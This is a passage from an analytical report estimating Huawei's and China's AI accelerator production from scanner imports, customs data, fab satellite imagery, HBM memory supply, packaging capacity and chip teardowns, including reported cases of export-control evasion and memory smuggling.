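| 330 | 40 | 4,800 | 13 |
| 200 | 19 | 6,100 | 10 |
| 200 | 40 | 2,900 | 21 |

China has many more scanners than that. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, but it doesn't separate immersion scanners from the older dry type.

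Even that total may be too low. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. ASML (2026) puts its immersion capacity at around 130 machines for 2026, which Tom's Hardware describes as a typical year. If China took 70% of 130 immersion scanners in 2024, it received about 90 that year. That would leave only 90 of the total for the three earlier years and all the dry scanners. The comparison is rough because the committee's percentages are probably shares of revenue, not of machines.

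Even on the table's most cautious assumptions, 180 immersion scanners could process more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month. That upper limit is too high to show whether SMIC's real capacity is 45,000 or 80,000 wafers a month, or whether Huawei has capacity for another 60,000 in its own fabs. It is more useful for checking the boldest claims, such as the reported target of 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. Meeting that target would take between 50 and 170 scanners, and 170 is almost as many as the Project says all of China's chipmakers imported in four years.

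Analysts also can't count only the machines that governments classify as advanced, because ASML's NXT:1980Di can make 7-nanometre chips, and the AI Futures Project says that China can still import it. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even some SMIC sites could receive this series. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that its companies stockpiled before the restrictions.

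Tokyo Electron's deliveries of coater/developers, or tracks, to China could serve as a separate check on the number of scanners. Every scanner works alongside a track, which spreads light-sensitive resist on the wafer before exposure and develops the pattern afterward. Fabs buy the two together, and Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Toolmakers' revenue and customs data

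Public records mostly give monetary values. Chinese customs recorded $47.1 billion of chipmaking equipment imports in 2024, including $14.3 billion from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* puts 2025 imports at $51.1 billion, up 4% from 2024. That increase implies about $49.1 billion for 2024, $2 billion more than TrendForce's figure, perhaps because the two sources include different customs categories.

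Other totals are harder to reconcile. The House committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the major foreign toolmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that the industry association SEMI put China's spending on wafer fab equipment that year at $49.5 billion. If SEMI's figure covers all suppliers, it barely exceeds the imports in the customs data, leaving almost no room for the billions of dollars' worth of tools that Chinese toolmakers sold. The customs data probably include parts or assembly machines that SEMI leaves out. None of these totals separates tools for AI chips from other tools.

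Toolmakers often ship machines from outside their home country. China's direct imports of chipmaking tools from the United States fell to about $2 billion in 2025, the lowest since 2017, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia $3.4 billion. TrendForce reports that the three leading American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years. Even if American companies sold every machine imported from Singapore and Malaysia, the three flows would total only $11.1 billion. Services, shipments from other countries and different reporting years could account for the rest. An estimate based on American export statistics would therefore leave out most of this trade.

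Customs data include details that company accounts lack. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) tracks imports by month and, for some countries, by machine type. It found that South Korea's lithography imports in April 2026 were up 286% on a year earlier, while China's equipment imports were comparatively weak. The data also show roughly where the equipment goes. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found imports increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters.

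Price changes can distort these estimates, though. China has been importing fewer high-end lithography machines at much higher unit prices, according to DIGITIMES's *China's high-end lithography imports shrink, unit prices soar*. An analyst who divided the new spending by the old price would overestimate the number of machines imported.

Quarterly figures are especially noisy. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, The Edge Singapore reported. By the second quarter of 2026, China accounted for about 14% of the company's sales. Chinese fab construction almost certainly didn't change that sharply. Immersion scanners cost tens of millions of dollars each, so a few early deliveries can change a quarter's figures. China's share also falls when other customers buy more, and ASML raised its forecast for total 2026 sales while that share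 was shrinking. The annual decline is smoother, from 41% of system sales in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

Sales by Besi, a Dutch maker of assembly equipment, would be even harder to interpret. Besi is a leading supplier of machines for hybrid bonding, which joins pieces of silicon directly through their copper contacts and lets chipmakers stack them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030. An earlier jump in Besi's Chinese revenue would not be clear evidence that production was starting, because Besi also sells ordinary assembly machines to plants that package phone and car chips, and regional revenue figures combine both kinds of machine.

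### Huawei's fab-building network

Regional totals don't identify the buyers. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. That would make the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

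The estimate dates from October 2024, so part of it was a forecast. It covers plants for memory, packaging and optical parts as well as logic chips. SemiAnalysis has since given other figures without reconciling them. Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that Huawei had bought about $8 billion of equipment in the previous year. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that it had bought more than $9 billion, without giving a period. The $9 billion figure can't be a running total, because the 2024 estimate implies about $13 billion for 2023 and 2024 together.

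Converting this spending into wafer capacity adds more uncertainty. At an illustrative $200 million of equipment per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, the $7.3 billion would equip fabs to process 36,500 wafers a month if all of it went to advanced logic, but only about 12,000 if a third did. Some of the money may have bought equipment that isn't used for production. Patel said that Huawei runs wafers through imported machines and its own copies side by side so that its engineers can calibrate the copies.

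The network's structure also makes purchases hard to trace. The US government restricts sales to companies on its Entity List, but many of the firms that Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala link to Huawei were not on it in 2024. Those firms could import most advanced equipment by saying they would use it to make ordinary chips.

### Fabs from above

The best-documented example is Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up that works with gallium nitride, a material for power and radio chips. Pengjin was not on the Entity List, but it was building a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab keeps its machines, across the street from PXW, an advanced logic chipmaker that was on the list. In 2024, Patel and colleagues published satellite images of this site and of Pensun, a new fab next door to SMIC in Shenzhen. The images show that the buildings are close together. The claim that Pengjin's tools would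 end up in PXW's fab is inferred from the ownership links and from how easily the two companies could share tools.

Analysts can use a series of dated images to measure a fab and see when workers finish the roof and add substations, cooling towers and gas tanks. The floor area limits how many machines can fit inside. The utilities help show when production starts. A fab without a large power supply isn't making chips in volume, so a model that includes wafers from a plant that still has no substation is wrong.

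Images can't show whether a fab makes 7-nanometre or 28-nanometre chips, because both kinds of fab use immersion scanners and look much the same from outside. They also don't show yield, or whether the wafers carry Ascend AI chips or phone processors. A finished building may be half empty for years while its owner waits for equipment.

Chipmakers can add some capacity without a new building. The House committee cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics, a Shanghai chipmaker, is preparing a 7-nanometre line at its existing fab there. The plant might look almost the same from above. A national estimate based on SMIC alone would also miss the new line.

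Even a machine's delivery address may not show which fab uses it. According to Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, an automated overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC fabs, one on the Entity List and the other allowed to import tools for older processes. A wafer could start in one building, go next door for a step on a newer machine, and come back.

### Stockpiles, diversion and spare parts

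Chinese companies have also bought equipment years before they needed it. When the United States announces new export controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all, and Patel and colleagues say that Chinese firms use the gap to order years' worth of tools. Buyers can store the machines and decide later which fab will get them, so a scanner imported in 2024 could first add to output in 2027. Total purchases over several years still give a ceiling on new capacity, but purchases in one year are a poor guide to the capacity added in the next.

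If a shell company with no obvious link to Huawei imports a scanner and passes it on, estimates for individual companies will be wrong, but China's total will still be right. The national total matters more for an international limit on a country's chips. It is wrong only when a machine enters China unrecorded, or when the exporter lists another country as the destination. Patel and colleagues point out that Dutch and Japanese rules do not cover re-exports, so restricted machines can reach China through a third country. Chinese import statistics might still include such a machine, but a count based on the toolmaker's sales by region would assign it to another region.

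The calculation also assumes that each machine performs as it did when it was sold. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML scanners with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production, according to the House committee. Faster or more accurate scanners raise the ceiling without new imports. A shortage of parts would lower it, because fabs would have to take some machines apart to keep others running.

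Engineers who maintain an ASML scanner know where it is and how heavily the fab uses it, although ASML does not publish those details by customer. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026.

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban sales and servicing of immersion scanners in China. By late July 2026 it had cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but no floor vote was scheduled. If it became law and the Netherlands cooperated, China would probably make fewer chips, but outsiders would lose their most direct knowledge of the machines that make them.

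### Chinese-made tools

Foreign records don't show the equipment that a fab buys at home. Chinese suppliers accounted for 35% of China's fab equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Their share was above 40% in etching and deposition and 25% in measurement, but only 18% in lithography, where most of the machines were for older processes or packaging. Since the end of 2025, companies adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

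Some Chinese toolmakers are almost as open about their revenue as the foreign ones. Naura, the largest, reported revenue of 27.1 billion yuan, or about $4 billion, for the first three quarters of 2025. Others publish very little, including SiCarrier, a private company with close ties to Huawei that showed around 30 tools at a trade fair in 2025.

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, the most important Chinese lithography company, was founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of state capital. It has begun to produce immersion scanners, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. It has no website, and Reuters identified it through a single anonymous source.

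In late July, The Straits Times reported that SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, would receive the machines during 2026. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. According to both accounts, the machines still need testing. They reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with repeated patterning.

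The company has not published its scanner's speed, the most important number for a count. As the wafer moves faster, bubbles form in the water and droplets stay behind on the silicon, which spoils the alignment that repeated patterning depends on. According to Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, a Chinese machine probably manages only a handful of wafers an hour, compared with the roughly 100 that a commercial machine needs.

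If Aishengna meets its plan, it will have 25 scanners in Chinese fabs by the end of 2027. At five wafers an hour, 80% uptime and 40 exposures per finished wafer, they could produce about 1,800 advanced wafers a month, or about 2% of the 80,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates for SMIC's advanced capacity in 2027. At 100 wafers an hour, they could produce 36,500, or almost half of that capacity. An output estimate based only on the number of scanners could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20.

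Most forecasters expect the change to take years. The AI Futures Project puts large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners for 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038. One of its two methods takes the 27 to 30 years that the global industry needed to get from early DUV machines to 7-nanometre production, and adds them to the dates of similar milestones at SMEE, a Chinese lithography company founded in 2002. The other treats the best Chinese machine of 2025 as equal to an ASML model of 2007, and gives a range of 2033 to 2036.

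Both methods depend on the history of a single successful company, whose machines Chinese engineers can study and whose former staff they can hire. Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030, while Epoch AI thinks advanced domestic lithography will probably come after 2030. An EUV machine is further off. A Chinese prototype has produced EUV light but no chips.

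A count could become unreliable before any of these dates. The Project's forecast covers machines good enough for large-scale commercial production, but a government that wanted AI chips badly enough could pay a fab to run slow scanners at a loss. Those wafers would not appear in ASML's accounts or in any customs data.

Foreign suppliers' sales would still provide some evidence for a while, because Chinese scanners depend on imports. Many of Aishengna's critical components come from Japan, and delays there have limited production in 2026. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, and four Japanese companies sell most of the wider class of resists that includes it. Resist sales could even be a better guide to output than the number of scanners, because a fab uses resist on every exposure and cannot store it for years, while a scanner can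 sit unused in a warehouse. But resist sales would not show how much was used for AI chips rather than phone chips or memory, and they would stop being useful once Chinese companies learned to make the resist.

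## Estimates from memory supply and packaging

On the central factory estimate, Huawei had enough logic dies in 2026 for about 5 million Ascend 910Cs. It probably had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for fewer than a million. Both figures are upper limits, but the memory-based figure is much closer to the number of chips Huawei could finish.

HBM is also easier to link to AI chips than wafers or lithography machines are, because it goes almost entirely into accelerators and each model needs a fixed amount. A 910C takes eight stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB), or 128 GB. When memory is the limiting input, the earlier formula for finished packages reduces to:

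finished packages = HBM available × packaging yield ÷ HBM per package

There is good evidence that memory was the limiting input in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, well below the 1.175 million it had enough dies to make. They also report that Chinese officials in trade talks asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

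The shortage continued in 2026. In October CXMT was planning to produce HBM3E, a recent, fast generation of HBM, even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive.

### The foreign stockpile

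Most of the HBM in Ascend chips so far came from South Korea. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in December 2024, after the US announced its controls but before they took full effect. At $15 per GB, the price Epoch AI uses for smuggled memory, the December shipments would have cost about $1.7 billion, which should be visible in South Korean export statistics.

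Epoch AI estimates how many of the 13 million stacks were left at the beginning of 2026. It assumes that 80% went to Huawei and subtracts the memory in the Ascends that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. It also assumes a packaging yield of 80%, so one set of memory was lost for every four finished chips.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Stacks that reached China | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's 80% share | 10.4 million |
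| Stacks in 300,000 finished 910Bs, at four each | 1.2 million |
| Stacks in 610,000 finished 910Cs, at eight each | 4.9 million |
| Stacks used, including those in failed packages | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left for 2026 | 2.8 million |
| 910Cs those could make, at 80% packaging yield | 280,000 |

The result is sensitive to its inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the packaging yield was 70%, Huawei used more memory on past chips and would also lose more on future ones, so the remainder falls from 280,000 chips to 150,000. At 60% it falls to 20,000, and at 90% it rises to 410,000. Changing Huawei's share of the stacks from 80% to 70% or 90% has the same effect as changing the yield by the same amount.

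The starting figure may also cover a longer period than the production that Epoch AI subtracts. If the 13 million stacks include deliveries from early 2024, some of them went into chips that Huawei made that year. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, followed by about 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs in 2025. Subtracting the memory in all of those chips leaves enough for only about 60,000 more 910Cs. That would fit their September 2025 forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM around the end of the year.

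The total number of chips that the stockpile could supply is less uncertain than the number left to make. Huawei's 10.4 million stacks are enough for about 1 million 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield, or 910,000 at 70%. An inspector counting existing Ascends would care more about that total than about how many Huawei finished each year. A national count would also have to include the 2.6 million stacks that went to other Chinese companies, enough for another 260,000 packages with as much memory as a 910C.

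### The 2026 estimate by memory source

Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate by matching each Ascend model to the memory that would fit it. The leftover Samsung stacks are mostly HBM2E, an older generation that suits the 910C but is too slow and has too little capacity for the Ascend 950DT. The 950DT needs newer memory, which Huawei could get from smugglers or from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer.

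| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably CXMT, but not HBM | A reported Huawei target |
| 910C | 280,000 | Foreign stockpile | The calculation above |
| 910C | 150,000 | Stockpile saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | Unusual revenue at two distributors |
| 950DT | 240,000 | CXMT and XMC | Forecasts of wafers and yields |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | Unusual revenue at two distributors |

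The total is 1.5 million, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. The match gives the estimate only modest support, because half of the estimate is a reported Huawei target.

The stockpile is the source with the strongest evidence. Researchers who took a 910C apart found Korean memory inside, and Samsung could legally ship HBM to China until the end of 2024. But the size of the stockpile depends on one research firm's figure. The 950PR number is a plan, and the Chinese HBM number is a forecast that reports from late 2026 have made less likely. The figures for smuggled memory have the weakest support, and 230,000 of the chips depend on them. Epoch AI calls that part of its estimate highly speculative and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

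### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggling on the public accounts of CoAsia and Faraday, which it describes as Samsung distributors. Both publish their revenue every month. When it rose sharply, analysts suspected that the extra money came from selling restricted HBM to China. Patel and colleagues allege that the companies supplied the memory attached to chips that did not work. This remains an allegation, and a distributor's revenue can also rise because it has a new customer or because memory prices have gone up.

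The method treats all revenue above the normal level as smuggled memory:

smuggled packages = extra revenue ÷ price per GB × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ GB per package

If the price is $15 per GB and Huawei's share and the packaging yield are both 80%, the 150,000 extra 910Cs imply about $450 million of unusual revenue in 2025. The 80,000 950DTs, at 96 GB each, imply about $180 million in 2026.

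Epoch's price of $15 per GB may be far too low for 2026. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of an HBM3E stack had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year, according to an investigation by The Information relayed in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). At Epoch's price, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the earlier figure well. At $4,000 a stack, the same $180 million would buy enough memory for only about 7,000 950DTs. The true number should be between that and the estimate at $15 per GB, since prices rose during the year and a street price includes every middleman's margin.

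Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that this trade through the two companies had stopped after they exposed it, because the revenue had returned to normal. They added that other smugglers could still be operating, and an estimate based on the two companies' accounts would miss them.

Stan describes one such route. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether they restrict a finished package depends on its processor. One smuggler therefore runs a firm that designs processors too weak for data centres, and packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Korean HBM to them. The packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for processors, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat them until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw away the processors.

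These shipments would appear in trade statistics as cheap processors. Even if the number of packages were known, the amount of usable memory would be a guess, because many stacks crack or warp on the way. Nobody has published volumes, seizures or failure rates for this route. Samsung and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, say they follow the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

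Smuggling could matter more in the next few years. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and that it has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If they do, the purchases will not appear in Huawei's accounts, and a forecast based only on Chinese-made HBM will be too low.

### How much HBM CXMT makes

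CXMT mostly makes ordinary memory for phones, computers and servers. It had capacity for a little over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. They think it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of that capacity. But it lacked the equipment to convert its lines. As with SMIC, the share of capacity that goes to AI chips is harder to estimate than the total.

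Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, while Grunewald forecast about 7 million. The table converts both forecasts into chips at an 80% packaging yield, assuming that Huawei gets all the memory and uses it for one chip model.

| Chip | From 2 million stacks | From 7 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 910C (eight stacks) | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| 950DT (four stacks) | 400,000 | 1.4 million |

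Patel and colleagues estimate slightly more, 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs from 2 million stacks. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks would make 250,000 chips, so they appear to allow nothing for packages that fail. Even 300,000 would be about 6% of the 5 million 910Cs that the logic dies would allow. Grunewald's higher forecast would also leave most of those dies unused.

Much of the gap between the two memory forecasts could come from timing. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. CXMT wouldn't reach the higher rate until December, so multiplying it by twelve, which gives 360,000 wafers, overstates the year's production. With a five-month lag, only wafers started by July can end up in a chip finished in 2026. If production grows steadily, CXMT would start about 86,000 wafers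 between January and July, in addition to perhaps 15,000 to 25,000 started in the last five months of 2025. Epoch AI says that accounting for the gradual growth and the lag reduces its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

Epoch's estimate of 240,000 950DTs implies that CXMT supplied about 1.4 million HBM stacks in time for 2026 chips, if the packaging yield is again 80%. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. Without the two timing adjustments, the figure would be about 5.6 million, much closer to Grunewald's 7 million. Two analysts who agree about CXMT's production could therefore publish very different numbers for the year if they treat timing differently.

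The yield is the other large unknown. An HBM stack works only if every layer and every connection works, so small losses compound:

stack yield = (chance that one layer works)^(number of layers)

With a 95% yield per layer, 66% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 54% of twelve-layer ones. Epoch AI believes CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks, and this difference in yield may be why. It may also be why Huawei lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT (four eight-layer stacks of 24 GB) as well as a 144 GB one (four twelve-layer stacks of 36 GB).

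Reuters put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If those figures describe whole eight-layer stacks, CXMT gets each layer right about 84% of the time and SK Hynix about 96%. Matching SK Hynix's yield would nearly triple CXMT's output from the same number of wafers. If the figures describe individual memory dies, the yield of finished stacks is even lower.

Epoch AI appears to have allowed for a yield in this range. With an illustrative memory die of 120 square millimetres, a wafer holds about 530 dies, enough for 66 eight-layer stacks. CXMT's 1.4 million stacks from roughly 100,000 wafers would be about 14 per wafer, just over a fifth of that maximum.

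### Late 2026 at CXMT

Reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that even 1.4 million stacks may be too many. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making HBM3E, but only in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, in which a factory makes early wafers before it has finished proving the process. In late October, a source told Reuters that CXMT expected limited production to begin within two months. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

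With the five-month lag, HBM3E wafers started in August would end up in finished accelerators the following January, so nearly all of this output belongs in the 2027 count. Any Chinese HBM in a 2026 chip must have come from earlier production, probably of an older generation.

That is hard to reconcile with the 950DT's specifications. The chip moves 4 terabytes a second through four stacks, or 1 terabyte a second each. A standard HBM3E stack can move up to 1.2 terabytes a second, but a standard HBM3 stack only about 0.8. One person told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT could therefore have trouble supplying the 950DT even with its newest product, unless Huawei uses its own design to get more speed from slower memory.

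Huawei is working on such designs. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will present one at a conference in February 2027, with a data connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard generation. That design bonds five layers of silicon, so an analyst who converted wafers into stacks by assuming eight layers of memory would get the wrong number of stacks. A conference paper doesn't show that Huawei is producing the memory in volume, but Downing reports that the company already ships its own HBM without naming who makes it.

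If Huawei finished no 950DTs in 2026, Epoch's total would fall from 1.5 million chips to 1.18 million, and the number with HBM from 750,000 to 430,000. Huawei probably did finish some, since it had scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter, but a late start would push most 950DTs into 2027.

Huawei will also have to compete for CXMT's memory. CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese designers, and Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, are among those testing them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, while CXMT's HBM production grows to 100,000 wafers a month. How the memory is split between companies affects how many chips China can make from the same supply, because each company's accelerators use different amounts.

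### AI chips without HBM

Estimates based on HBM are least reliable for the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. The chip has as much memory as the 910C, 128 GB, but only half the bandwidth. Huawei was also mass-producing it in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips.

A picture that supposedly shows the 950PR also suggests that the chip doesn't use HBM. HBM has to sit right beside the logic die because thousands of tiny wires connect the two, and the parts that look like memory are too far from the logic dies for that. Someone would have to take a 950PR apart to be sure, and CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that fits neither category.

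If Epoch is right, a perfect count of every HBM stack in China would still miss 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch expects for 2026. Counting LPDDR wouldn't help much, because China makes so much of it. Killian (2026) reports in *China's CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production Ahead Of Samsung & SK Hynix* that CXMT has started mass production of the next generation, LPDDR6, for a Xiaomi folding phone.

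With 128 GB in each chip and an 80% packaging yield, making 750,000 950PRs takes about 120 million GB of memory. Assuming, for illustration, 1,500 GB of working memory per wafer, that is 80,000 wafers a year, or between 2% and 3% of CXMT's capacity. Even if Huawei doubled its production of the chip, the change would be hard to detect among CXMT's sales to phone makers. The number of 950PRs therefore depends on logic dies, packaging and demand, so the main evidence is again the logic estimates, which are too imprecise for other Ascends.

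How far Huawei can take this approach depends on how useful the chips are. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that slower memory would not suit leading language models or large-scale use. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. Huawei responded by aiming the 950PR at prefill, the stage when a model reads a user's prompt, which depends less on memory bandwidth. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips with this slower memory, according to Epoch AI, though it could change them if the shortage continued.

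### Packaging capacity and yield

Even with enough dies and memory, Huawei needs packaging capacity to join them. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience packaging ordinary chips, and Patel and colleagues say that both are also building capacity to stack HBM from CXMT's wafers. If their HBM and accelerator work share equipment or engineers, expanding one could slow the other.

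Interposers connect the dies and memory, so the number Huawei needs gives a rough idea of how much packaging capacity it requires. If each package needs 2,500 square millimetres of interposer, enough for two logic dies of the 910C's size and eight memory stacks, a wafer holds about 15 interposers. At an 80% packaging yield, the 750,000 chips with HBM in Epoch's 2026 estimate would take about 5,200 interposer wafers a month. The 950DT is smaller, so the real figure would be lower. Packaging the 5 million 910Cs that the logic dies would allow would take about 35,000 wafers a month. If the HBM shortage suddenly ended, Huawei might therefore run short of packaging before it had used up its logic dies.

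Packaging yield also depends on the chip's design. If each part has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, about 82% of packages with ten parts, like the 910C, will work, compared with 89% of packages with six, like the 950DT. Using 80% for both would slightly underestimate the 950DT's yield. Huawei plans to improve the performance of later Ascends mainly by putting larger or additional dies in each package. That will create more chances for a failure, and each failure will waste more silicon and memory.

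Epoch AI assumes that HBM will limit production through 2028 and does not model packaging capacity separately. It says its estimates of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM would still be upper limits if packaging or logic dies ran short before memory did.

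## Evidence from examining the chips

The factory and memory estimates both use measurements from laboratories that buy chips and take them apart. The area of the 910C's logic die determines how many dies fit on a wafer, and the number of memory stacks in each 910C (eight) determines how many chips a stockpile of memory can supply. These measurements hold for nearly every chip of the same design. Laboratories can also find out which companies made a chip's parts, but two chips with the same name can have parts from different companies.

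### What a teardown measures

Technicians begin a teardown by removing the package from its circuit board and X-raying it to count the dies inside. They then expose the silicon with heat, acid or grinding, measure each die and read any markings its designer left on it. The markings usually identify the design but not the date that die was made.

To identify the factory, the laboratory strips the die layer by layer, or cuts through it and examines the slice under an electron microscope. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) uses two kinds of electron microscopy and tests of the materials to work out how SMIC built a Huawei phone processor, from the transistors up to the wiring. One useful measurement is the pitch, the distance at which a pattern of lines repeats. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports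 a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in the tightest wiring on SMIC's process.

One measurement isn't enough to identify a process or judge how good it is. James reports that SMIC's process has a finer wiring pitch than Intel's 18A but a 38% lower transistor density. Analysts compare many of a chip's dimensions and materials with those of a chip whose maker they already know. SemiAnalysis, for example, compared the Kirin with a MediaTek phone chip made by TSMC.

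Software can reveal part of a chip's structure without damaging it. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) measured how long each core of a working Ascend 950PR took to fetch data from the same memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups, which matched the chip's two dies. This kind of test can confirm how many dies a chip has, but not who made them.

Shan and Patel also found that the Ascend 950 comes in many variants. Huawei grades both its dies and its memory stacks, and pairs weaker memory with weaker dies.

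Huawei's management software listed 128 GB of HBM on one 950PR, although Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something closer to phone memory. The software may label the memory on every Ascend chip as HBM. If the 950PR does use HBM, the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch's 2026 estimate would need at least 6 million stacks the size of the 910C's, several times what Chinese factories seem able to make.

### Foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

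In October 2024, people familiar with a TechInsights teardown said the firm had found a TSMC-made Ascend 910B in at least one Huawei accelerator, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Earlier reports had named SMIC as the chip's manufacturer.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained the next chip, the 910C, and completed its first analyses. It found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in "multiple samples", according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The full Bloomberg article, reposted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix memory came from two different samples. TechInsights therefore opened at least two 910Cs, and would have missed one of the memory suppliers if it had opened only one.

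Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) make a broader claim in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that every one contained TSMC dies. They don't say how many chips were obtained.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US rules cut the company off. But Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, later ordered a chip from TSMC that closely resembled Huawei's original Ascend 910, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Sophgo did not disclose that it would resell the dies to Huawei, according to the reposted Bloomberg article.

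The 2024 teardown exposed the scheme. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the US government. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, but the US government blacklisted it in January 2025, according to Verdict. The same month, the US government introduced a rule that lets only approved companies order advanced chips from foundries such as TSMC.

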